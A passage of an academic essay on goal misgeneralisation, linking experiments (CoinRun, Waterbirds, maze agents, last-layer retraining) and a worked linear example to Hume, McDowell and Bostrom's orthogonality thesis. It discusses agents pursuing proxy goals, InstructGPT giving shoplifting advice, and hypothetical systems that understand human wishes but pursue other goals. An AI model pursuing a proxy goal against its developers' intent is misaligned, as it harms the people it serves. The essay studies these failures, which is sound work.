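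Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's two outputs, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is coming. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor seems to have learned to go right, and the critic to assign high value to being at the wall. Both outputs draw on the same layers, so differences in what those layers represent can't explain why the outputs diverge. At least part of the failure must come from how the outputs use the shared information.

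The experiments therefore leave open whether the CoinRun agent has a concept of a coin. The question is easier to answer for a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests that can be read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained one to cross a grid to a goal without touching lava. The tree essentially learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It could reach the goal in training without any test for the goal, so an agent can look competent and purposeful while representing nothing about its intended goal. Neural networks may differ, because they can carry a great deal of information that their behaviour doesn't depend on.

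### Dividing the world up differently

Networks may also learn a feature their designers did not have in mind. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a choice of colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied the same choice and traced a seeming preference for shape to the colour channel through which an agent detected its goal. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. How strongly agents preferred a red line to a green one predicted whether they would choose the red line over the yellow gem. An agent that detected its goal through the red channel could therefore easily be mistaken for one that preferred lines.

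Mismatches like this also matter when one party tries to infer another's values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that what people value, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they are using. Suppose someone waiting to cross a road stands in a bike lane without realizing it. An observer who assumes she knows about bike lanes might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

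They set out the argument in terms of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer works backwards from behaviour to the rewards behind it. Given a sequence of states and actions ζ, the observer estimates the reward function R by

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the standard method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture T of which actions lead where. Rane and colleagues replace this with the person's construal T̃, a simplified picture that may leave things out, and estimate both together:

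P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

They also give a limit on how far apart two learners can end up on the real task when only one models the construal. The limit is the product of the largest difference between T and T̃, the largest possible reward, and γ/(1 − γ)², where γ sets how much later rewards count. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small conceptual difference can in principle have large effects on a learner that plans far ahead.

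Rane and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The only way to the bakery is through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes for fast food. They built mazes on this pattern, with blocks that have notches that a walker can pass through. A simulated walker who didn't understand notches reached her favourite goal in only one maze out of three. The standard method confidently inferred that she preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred her preference correctly. The researchers also asked 100 people to judge the same routes, and their answers were much closer to the joint method's.

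This resembles Blum's case of John on the train, though the comparison is an inference. An observer who assumed John had noticed the standing woman's discomfort would think him callous. Panizza's suggestion about the priest and the Levite is similar. In each case, we misjudge someone's values by assuming that he sees what we see.

However, the argument needs adapting to explain goal misgeneralisation. In Rane and colleagues' examples, the person lacks the concept and the observer has the more accurate map. The CoinRun agent is itself supposed to lack a concept, and it receives the reward directly instead of inferring it from someone's behaviour. A closer case would be an office program with no concept of injury that watches a good first-aider at work. If everyone she treated had filed a complaint, the program could conclude that she valued answering complaints, because it couldn't formulate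 the better explanation. Inferring her construal wouldn't help unless the program could consider the right one.

### Similarity and human values

If the missing concept is the problem, a learner with concepts more like ours should pick up our values more easily. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They collected short written descriptions of actions, asked people to rate them, and asked both people and language models how similar the actions were. Each set of similarity judgements served as a learning agent's fixed representation, so the agent could learn which actions people approved of but couldn't change which actions it treated as alike.

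In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent received a random 10 of 50 actions, picked one and got a slightly noisy version of that action's moral score as a reward. Wynn and colleagues recorded the average score and the number of bad actions taken (those scoring under 50). They ran the experiment for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. The more closely an agent's similarity judgments about actions matched people's, the faster it learned, the fewer bad actions it took while learning, and the better it did with actions it had never tried.

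Some mathematics explains why. The agent predicts the value of a new action from the values of known ones, weighted by similarity. With two known actions, equally similar to the new one, the prediction is

ŷ = c(y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + d)

where y₀ and y₁ are the known values, c is the similarity of the new action to each of them, d is their similarity to each other, and σ² is each action's variance. Suppose that an assistant has learned that stealing sweets scores −1 and that stealing a bicycle scores −2, with σ² = 1 and d = 0.5, and that the new action is stealing medicine. If it treats this as people would, with c = 0.6, it predicts −1.2. If its representation barely connects the new theft with the old ones and c is 0.1, it predicts −0.2 and may well go ahead. Wynn and colleagues show that mistakes about how new actions resemble old ones do more damage than equal mistakes about how the old ones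 resemble each other.

This is the best evidence that what a learner treats as alike affects how well it learns values. It also fits McDowell's claim that our ability to go on in the same way depends on a shared sense of which things are similar, though that link is an inference. Wynn and colleagues call the choices in their task "morally-salient", but only in the loose sense that the actions are morally good or bad.

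The result is less decisive than it looks. When people judge how alike two actions are, they probably consider how bad the actions are. An agent that starts from those judgements therefore probably already has some of the moral information it is supposed to learn, which may explain its success as much as better concepts do. Wynn and colleagues claim only that human-like representation is helpful, not that it is sufficient. Their agents also received feedback on each action they took, whereas no level in the original CoinRun training separated the coin from the wall.

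### Whether the agent overlooked anything

The most serious objection to the never-learned view is that the agent cannot have overlooked a distinction that was absent from its training. In the training levels, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward, so the agent had no evidence that one was the goal and the other a coincidence. Langosco and colleagues accept this. They call the mapping from states to rewards underspecified, and they say that misgeneralisation is unavoidable in such cases unless the algorithm's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, happen to match what the designers intended. Experiments such as those of Brown and Young show that these biases can depend on which features are most salient.

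Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the objection precise. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. Training on such a level cannot penalise pursuing the proxy. They prove that even adding a few distinguishing levels may not prevent misgeneralisation. If these levels make up a fraction α of training, and total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average reward. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore settle on that policy whenever α ≤ ε. The proof shows only that misgeneralisation is possible under these conditions, and in CoinRun, making 2% of the training levels distinguishing was enough to prevent most of it.

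Their remedy is to train against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralisation, and in their grid-world experiments it reduced the problem but did not always remove it. However, it works only if someone can supply distinguishing levels for the adversary to find and a correct reward for them.

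A defender can reply that a person with the right concepts would have seen the difference. Anyone playing CoinRun would notice the coin and the end wall, and would probably guess that the coin was the point. This is true of people who are familiar with money and video games, but someone who had never come across either might run to the wall too. The familiar player is drawing on evidence that the agent never had, so her success doesn't show that the agent misused the evidence it had.

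The reply also assumes that there is a right answer for her to see. The right answer about the coin depends entirely on what the designers wanted. If they had wanted the agent to reach the wall and had put the coin there as decoration, the same agent would have generalised perfectly. But the burnt hand in the office hurts whatever the developers had in mind. So the reply is stronger for moral features than for coins, at least for those who think, as Panizza's Murdoch does, that moral perception can be right or wrong about something real.

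In its most defensible form, the reply is only that the person would see two possible goals. She might not know which was intended, but she could ask, whereas an agent that can't tell the two apart could not. Shah and colleagues suggest building something like this into AI systems by keeping all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to humans when those functions disagree. They warn that a system that acts only when all the functions agree may be too cautious to be useful. The proposal also works only if the learner can represent both candidate goals, which is the ability the network lacks on the never-learned view.

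Still, having the right concepts isn't enough. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant whose designers have given it the features its user cares about: cost, stops and night flights. It only has to learn how much weight she gives each one. She dislikes all three, but her past choices fit equally well with hating stops and liking expensive night flights, which is what the assistant infers. It therefore books the wrong flight despite having all the relevant concepts.

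Some of their experiments point the same way. In one, an agent in a grid world collects apples, which earn reward, and shields, which earn no reward but protect it from monsters. They trained it on short episodes in which monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training did distinguish the two, since it had received reward for apples and never for shields. But it is hard to say which concept the agent lacked, since it handled apples, shields and monsters well. A defender of the view could say that it never learned that shields are useful only while there are monsters. That is possible, but it extends the view from missing a feature to missing a fact about when a feature matters.

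The language model cases are even harder for the never-learned view to explain. Gopher, which requested the value of 6, produced the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, and its prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. It had evidently learned something about unknowns, so the mistaken request looks more like the result of a tendency to start with a question than of a missing concept.

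Only one of Shah and colleagues' examples involves a plainly moral feature, and they call it a possible case. InstructGPT, a language model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that the tuning included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" suited nearly every question the model saw. They also point out that the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have been wrong. Neither explanation requires the model to lack a concept of harm. Its advice included disguising the goods and bribing or threatening an employee, so it could at least connect theft with concealment and coercion.

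## The view that the feature is represented but has too little influence

InstructGPT's shoplifting advice suggests another explanation. Perhaps networks that go wrong often represent the relevant feature, but another feature influences the output so much more that the relevant one rarely changes it. Blum's case of Tim is a rough human parallel, because what Tim had seen made no difference when he got into the taxi.

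### The office program in numbers

Suppose the office program boils each case down to two numbers, x₁ for signs of injury and x₂ for a complaint. The right answer y is +1 if the program should help and −1 if it should not. The program calculates

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and helps when ŷ is positive. In the training records both features always agree with the right answer, but the complaint is the stronger signal, because it arrives on a standard form. Let x₁ = y and x₂ = 3y.

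The squared error in every case is then (1 − w₁ − 3w₂)², so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the records perfectly. These include (1, 0), which relies only on injuries, and (0, 1/3), which relies only on complaints. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here that direction is always (1, 3), so training that starts from zero weights ends at (0.1, 0.3). When someone is hurt and complains, the injury contributes 0.1 to the output and the complaint contributes 0.9.

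For the colleague who burns a hand and keeps quiet, x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −3. The output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the program doesn't help. A probe would still detect the injury perfectly, since x₁ is one of the two numbers the program works with. Ablation would change little, because setting x₁ to zero in an ordinary case of injury only lowers the output from 1 to 0.9. Steering would work, but only if it raised x₁ from 1 to above 9.

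If the complaint were the weaker signal, with x₂ = y/3, gradient descent would end at weights (0.9, 0.3), and the output for the silent colleague would be 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The reward and the reliability of each feature are the same as before; only the strength of the signal differs. Influence grows with the square of signal strength, so a signal three times as strong has nine times the influence.

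A few exceptions in the records would settle which feature matters, but gradient descent could take a long time to respond to them. Suppose the complaint points the wrong way in 1% of cases. The only weights that fit every case are now (1, 0). How quickly training approaches them depends on the average products of the features, which are 1 for x₁², 9 for x₂² and 2.94 for x₁x₂. The matrix of these averages has the eigenvalues

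λ = 5 ± √(25 − 0.3564) ≈ 9.96 and 0.036

and the error in the weights shrinks at a rate proportional to 9.96 in one direction and 0.036 in the other, which is about 280 times more slowly. The fast direction is roughly (1, 3), which raises both weights together. The slow one is roughly (3, −1), which shifts influence from complaints to injuries.

If each step moves the weights by 0.1 times the gradient of half the average squared error, then after one step the weights are about (0.1, 0.29) and the average squared error has dropped from 1 to 0.03. The output for the silent colleague is still −0.78, and it takes about 160 more steps to become positive. A developer who stopped training once the error looked small would stop much too early.

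### Classifiers that can tell the birds apart

The worked example assumes that the program has x₁. Whether real networks also represent the features they neglect is an empirical question, and much of the early evidence comes from research on shortcut learning. A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider shortcut learning similar to goal misgeneralisation, although a classifier only assigns labels.

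Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures for training classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, about 5%, break this pattern. The researchers also trained a network on a version with no exceptions. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, this network was right 38.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst accuracy was 94%. A network trained on birds without backgrounds reached 95.5%.

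So the network could tell the birds apart almost perfectly, but the background overrode this ability. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a Waterbirds network's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as the office program adds up injury and complaint.

These networks had first trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs and may have learned about birds there, so Kirichenko and colleagues trained others from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn. The bottom half was a harder pair to learn, either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When both halves predicted the right answer in every training picture, the networks relied entirely on the top half, and they got every picture wrong in their worst group of pictures whose halves conflicted.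 But a simple linear classifier could still tell 7s from 9s, and coats from dresses, using the networks' late activations. It did much worse with cars and trucks, the hardest pair, unless the halves had conflicted in at least 1% of the training pictures.

Networks often represent the features they use too little, but not always. With the cars and trucks, a perfectly reliable shortcut seems to have kept the network from learning the harder feature well, which supports the never-learned view. Kirichenko and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, who built data sets on which networks failed to represent some useful features at all.

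If the trouble lies in how a network weights its features, a developer should be able to leave most of the network alone. Kirichenko and colleagues threw away only the last layer, which combines the features into a decision, and trained a new one on a small set of examples in which every combination was equally common. They tried this on four standard tasks:

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
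|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Words like "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

This method did slightly better on the bird data than the best method that retrains the whole network. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut usually gives the right answer, and a network that stops using it gets some easy cases wrong.

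The last layer isn't always the main problem. Image classifiers tend to rely on an object's texture, while people rely on its shape. When the two conflicted in a picture, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on pictures without the usual textures raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

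### When a feature is readable but idle

A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a probe estimated distances to a goal in a maze. The goal's position fixes these distances, so a flexible probe can compute them from any activations that identify the goal. The probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it read a learned representation, a random scrambling of the goal's coordinates, or the coordinates themselves.

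If a representation is any pattern that carries information about a feature, the random scrambling counts as a representation of distance, and a network can easily represent hurt. To be interesting, the view needs the stronger claim that the information is in a form the network could act on after a modest change to its weights. The retraining results support this claim for birds and hair colour, because a linear last layer can do little processing of its own.

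Many data sets used to train robots always pair a given scene with the same task, so a robot can do well without following its instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was also in view and within reach. Across four models in simulation, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Physical robots running two of the models behaved similarly. Linear probes nonetheless recovered the requested object from the models' activations with high accuracy.

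The worry about probes applies here too, because the instruction names the object, so a probe could succeed on activations that merely preserved the wording. But Jiang and colleagues also decoded provisional movements from the layers that generate actions, and these changed when the instruction named another object. Replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence also cut one model's success rate on one group of tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%. So the name of the requested object reached the part of the model that chooses movements, but it hardly ever determined which object the robot picked up. This is fairly close to what the view says about the burnt hand.

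### Predictivity and availability

In the worked example, the stronger signal has more influence. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* tests how far this holds in trained networks. The researchers generated data with two noisy features and separately controlled how well each feature predicted the label and how strongly it appeared in the input, which is one form of availability. Networks relied more on the more available feature when both were equally predictive. If the gap in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks.

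An image classifier shown pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square also relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Networks trained on Waterbirds got better at recognising birds on the wrong background when the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour.

The paper also derives a rule for an approximation of a simple nonlinear network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how well the feature separates the two labels. A feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that does so 70% of the time has a μ of about 0.52, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's amplification is about two and a half times the other's.

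Linear models were relatively unbiased in these experiments, whereas the linear model in the office example was strongly biased, probably because the data differed. The paper's features were noisy and often disagreed, so the data determined the best weights, which a linear model can reach however strong or weak the signals are. In the original office records the features never disagreed, so only signal strength could decide between them. When 1% of the records were exceptions, signal strength affected only how long the program took to reach the right weights. The paper argues that the bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks, which include all practical ones.

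A network can also learn more than one shortcut. In the Waterbirds experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, most of the birds were landbirds, and this imbalance became a separate shortcut. The paper's measure of availability can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

### The cheese and the dish

These were all classifiers, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that pursue a goal. In one of their environments, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training levels the cheese is on a dish, so heading for the dish works just as well. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, which mark where things are. In the main experiments, one channel showed the cheese and six identical channels showed the dish. This duplication was the only difference between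 the cheese and the dish as possible goals.

The researchers then varied the number of dish channels. With one channel, even standard training was fairly robust, including when very few training levels separated the cheese from the dish. Extra channels made the agents significantly more likely to go for the dish when the two were apart. This roughly matches the office arithmetic, in which each duplicate adds its own share of influence under gradient descent. With six dish channels and one cheese channel, the dish would have 6/7 of the influence, and with one of each, the two would have equal influence. The comparison is only rough because the agents were not linear models.

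Including rare levels that separated the two goals helped, and the benefit grew with longer training. With six dish channels, standard training produced agents that went for the cheese once about 1% of the levels were of this kind. In the two other environments, this took about 10%. When only 0.1% of levels separated cheese and dish, agents still pursued the wrong goal after 200 million training steps but gradually improved after that, as one would expect if the correction lay along a slow direction. With even fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most versions of the adversarial method achieved in 200 million. With the adversary, the agent met the rare levels much more often, and extra dish channels made little difference.

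### What maze agents come to prefer

Brown and Young report that a feature's influence also depends on what an agent learned earlier. They trained agents in small mazes to reach a goal object, such as a red cross. The goals came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents each trained on one of the twelve combinations, and copies of each then trained in a second stage on one of eight red or black goals, which made 108 agents for the main analysis. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first, over 100 attempts at each of 276 pairings. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that no training goal had.

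Nothing in training had prepared the agents for a choice between two unfamiliar objects, so they could have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score s and assumed that an agent picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairings and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases. This average covers 298 agents because it includes another 190 that had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

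Shape usually outweighed colour, but how much depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Early goals also persisted. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds at the end. When two successive goals shared a feature, the shared feature blocked learning of the new one. After training on red diamonds, training on red crosses strengthened the preference for red and produced only a weak preference for crosses.

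Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history alone. It gives an object the value

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features and w holds ten numbers that change during simulated training. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. If w starts at zero and the agent trains on a goal with features φ_g, another object φ′ ends up with a value proportional to

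φ′ · SSᵀφ_g / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²

For two features with strengths 1 and 3 and no spillover, this gives shares of 0.1 and 0.9, exactly as in the office example. With the values that Brown and Young fitted, an agent that trains on a red cross gets 67% of the object's value from its shape and 33% from its colour. For a red diamond the shape's share is only 44%. If the agent trains on red diamonds first and red crosses second, the cross shape ends up with 25% of a red cross's value, down from 67%. (These shares ignore a slightly negative starting value in the fitted model.)

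The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. On training histories not used for fitting, the average divergence between its predictions and the agents' choices was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted agents with two stages far better than that baseline. But a version without the order of the stages predicted almost as well, so order matters less overall than the striking cases suggest.

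All the agents had the same architecture and learning algorithm, and each training history had only one run. A bigger limitation here is that Brown and Young studied only behaviour. They showed that features differ in influence in a regular way, but not whether the features with little influence are represented. An agent that passes by diamonds might represent them clearly, faintly or not at all.

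### Whether moral features are like this

These experiments used cheese, crosses and birds, and none shows a network representing a moral feature while acting on something else. That may well matter, because the mouse had a ready-made channel for cheese, and the office program in the worked example had a ready-made number for injuries. A program that reads real messages would have to build its representation of hurt from remarks such as a question about whether someone's hand is any better. That may be more like telling cars from trucks than 7s from 9s. If so, a reliable shortcut could keep the representation from forming properly, and the view that the feature is never learned would be right about the office program.

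The toxic comments come closest to a moral case, because whether a comment is toxic is at least partly a moral matter. The misleading feature, a mention of a group such as Muslims or women, has no bearing on toxicity. A new last layer helped, so the network already represented some information about toxicity that it wasn't using. But the network still got about three in ten comments wrong in the worst group, and labelling a comment is a much smaller task than recognising what to do about it.

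One point in the view's favour is that the arithmetic applies whatever the features represent. If a network represents hurt and complaints in the way the example assumes, gradient descent will favour the stronger signal, regardless of hurt's moral importance. But we lack evidence that networks do represent such features and that the proxies for them usually have stronger signals. Experiments that remove moral components from language models bear on the first claim more directly than experiments involving cheese.

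It is also unclear how much influence would be enough. With the weights (0.9, 0.3), the silent colleague gets help because the injury outweighs the missing complaint, while with (1, 0) complaints never count. McDowell's silencing differs from both, since danger gives his brave man no reason to leave in one situation but would in another. A linear model uses the same weights in every case, so it can outweigh a feature or ignore it everywhere, but it cannot silence the feature only when something more important is at stake. A nonlinear network could in principle do this, since one feature can switch off the effect of another, but the experiments with classifiers and agents did not test for this.

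### Remedies

If the office program already represents hurt, its developers don't need to teach it what an injury is. They need cases in which the two features vary independently, and they may only need to retrain the last layer on them. In the worked example, such cases reduce the gap between the slow and fast directions from a factor of 280 to a factor of 9. In an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose action and value outputs had learned different things, both outputs might need to be retrained this way.

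However, someone has to realise that complaints are the proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later method that doesn't require anyone to sort examples into balanced groups. It gives extra weight to held-back training examples on which the network does badly. That helps when the records contain some exceptions, but the office records contain none, so the program would do well on every held-back case and the method would have no failures to give extra weight to.

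Developers could also weaken the proxy's signal, for example by passing complaints to the program as ordinary text without the standard form. This is equivalent to shrinking the background behind the birds or giving the dish one channel. Brown and Young's results suggest starting early, though this extrapolates from coloured shapes in mazes. A program that first learned to respond to injuries might give complaints less influence when they appeared later, whereas one that already relied on complaints might be slow to learn anything from injuries that came with them.

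Retraining only the last layer would also test the diagnosis. If a few hundred well-chosen cases were enough to make the program help silent people, usable information about injuries must already have been reaching that layer. The failure would then also meet Shah and colleagues' condition that a little further tuning can fix it. If retraining the last layer failed but retraining the whole network succeeded, either the program had never learned to represent injuries or the information had faded in the earlier layers, as information about shape seems to in classifiers that rely on texture.

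## The view that seeing what matters is not the same as caring about it

On this view, better moral perception doesn't correct a wrong goal. Retraining the last layer to give information about injuries more influence might not make the office program help, because that information may already have all the influence the program's goal requires. Suppose its goal is to keep the complaints queue empty, and it has learned that signs of injury are the best early predictor of complaints. It represents hurt accurately and uses this information constantly, but it ignores the silent colleague because she isn't going to complain. Teaching it more about injuries, and about which people keep quiet about them, would only make it better at predicting whom it can ignore without receiving a complaint.

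### Hume's division

The view goes back to the philosopher David Hume. According to Bostrom's summary in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Hume thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what it would be good to do, can't move anyone to act without some desire.

McDowell states the argument carefully, because it threatens his claim that virtue is a sensitivity. It holds that a faculty that gives us knowledge shows us how the world is, whatever we want, while what a person wants is a fact about that person. So perceiving a situation can supply at most part of a reason for acting, and an appetite or concern has to supply the rest. On this view, someone who calls kindness a kind of perception has counted the concern as part of the perception and projected human purposes onto the world.

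The Humean can lay out a kind person's reasons as a short argument: one should help people who are in discomfort; this woman is in discomfort; so I should help her. On this account, the kind person perceives only that the woman is in discomfort. The first premise expresses the state of the kind person's will, and calling it knowledge is a way of praising it. The passenger who notices the woman standing but keeps her own seat could then see exactly what a kind person sees. So could Murdoch's Julius King, who reads people well and uses what he sees to hurt them.

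Inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar division, with one term for how the world works and another for what the person wants. One can change the second term without changing the first. A trained network has no such labelled parts, so we would have to find out whether its aims can also be changed without changing its knowledge.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known counterpart for AI is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. On this view, a superintelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent.

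Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man will accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because he could still be excellent at planning.

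Hume's theory supports the thesis but isn't necessary for it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire could override them. A very intelligent system might also never acquire those beliefs, or might be so unlike us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom goes further and supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts which motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. Even then, he says, a system could plan extremely well while lacking some faculty that full comprehension requires. McDowell could accept this. He would say that the superintelligent queue-emptier fails to see something, and Bostrom could agree but add that this makes it no less powerful. So the orthogonality thesis leaves open whether an agent with a terrible goal has failed to see what matters, though it is often quoted as if it showed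 that knowing and caring are separate.

It also concerns only what is possible, not how often training on human text and human feedback will produce a system that understands people well but has different goals.

### Knowing what we meant

A forum argument, known by the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care", applies the same distinction to instructions. Suppose someone tells a very capable system to make people happy, and it plans to drug everyone. Critics object that a system smart enough to outwit people would realise they would hate this. The usual answer is that the system may realise it without caring.

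A system's understanding of our wishes is part of its picture of the world, which improves as the system becomes more capable. But what it pursues depends on what its makers managed to put into it earlier, when neither they nor the system understood human values very well. Later learning what they meant gives it no reason to act differently unless it already wanted to do what they meant. Its makers therefore can't rely on its later understanding to choose its goal, because the goal determines how it uses that understanding.

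*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that training on huge amounts of human writing probably gives a language model human-like concepts of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early on. The essay grants that a model could have these concepts and not care about them. But developers no longer have to fix a system's aims before it understands the words for them, and later training can draw on concepts the model already has.

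Some people in these debates add that current models mostly do what users intend, rather than merely predicting it. This is some evidence that the models care, or have whatever plays the same role in a network. It is weaker evidence about how they would act in unfamiliar conditions, because the office program also did what its developers intended as long as everyone who was hurt complained.

### McDowell's reply

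McDowell denies that the unmoved person sees the situation as the virtuous person does. He claims that a contrary desire clouds the unmoved person's view, and he also argues that the Humean can't separate seeing what matters from caring about it.

The woman in the earlier example misses a party because she sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact. The Humean has to explain this as plain awareness of the trouble, which by itself would move nobody, plus some desire. Concern for her friends isn't enough, since she could have it and still think she ought to be at the party. Her whole conception of how to live would be enough, but if no one can state that conception apart from how she sees particular situations, the Humean can't add it to her awareness as something separate.

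The Humean may want the concerns behind virtuous actions to be more like hunger. Anyone can understand hunger, whatever they value, and can see why a hungry person looks for food. McDowell finds it very implausible that an outsider could understand all of these concerns in that way, without understanding how a virtuous person sees things. Even if an outsider could, the concerns would explain only why the virtuous person cares about her friend, not why that concern came first on this occasion.

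This is a better argument than the appeal to clouding, but it relies on the disputed claim that no one can codify a moral outlook. It also moves from "we can't describe these two things separately" to "they are not two things". That step is doubtful for networks, because a researcher can isolate a direction and remove it without being able to say what it responds to. Two parts of a mechanism might therefore be separable even if our descriptions of them are not.

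A subtler opponent could give up the division and say only that we have such perceptions because our upbringing led us to care about certain things, so the perceptions can't be knowledge of an independent reality. McDowell admits he can't deal with this objection properly in the paper. He suspects it comes from assuming that only science can tell us what is real.

Bakhurst holds that moral reasons don't depend on desires and don't need a foundation in pure practical reason. But a reason can apply to someone who isn't moved by it. Even if the queue-emptier had every reason to help the silent colleague, we wouldn't know whether it had failed to see the reason or had seen it and been unmoved.

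In his notes, McDowell also concedes that a person can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it is close enough to their own. This matters more for language models than it did for him. To understand a virtuous person's action, an observer must share her sense of what is salient "or at least comprehend" it. Knowing what a virtuous person would find salient is therefore a state between the inert awareness and the virtuous person's perception. A novelist needs this knowledge to write characters who are morally better than she is. It is also all that the genie needs, and a model trained on human writing might become very good at it.

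### Whether the reply can be stated for a network

If seeing what matters just means being in the state that produces the right conduct, every network that misbehaves has by definition failed to see what matters. McDowell comes close to this definition when he writes that a genuine perception of the relevant kind "would necessitate action". His defender needs evidence of seeing other than the conduct that seeing is supposed to explain, because otherwise the view could not be false of any network.

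One candidate for perception is what the network represents before it decides. If the two-number program relies only on injuries, its output is x₁, and it helps when x₁ is positive. A copy with the weight changed from 1 to −1 refuses to help exactly when someone is hurt. Every probe on x₁ gives the same result for both programs, so if perception is whatever comes before the final weight, two programs can perceive the same thing and do the opposite. The CoinRun agent is a less artificial example because its actor and critic used the same layers and still diverged.

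A defender of McDowell can fairly reply that neither program sees anything in his sense, because x₁ is only the inert awareness. But the defender then has to say what else seeing requires. If it requires a final weight with the right sign, the claim is again true by definition.

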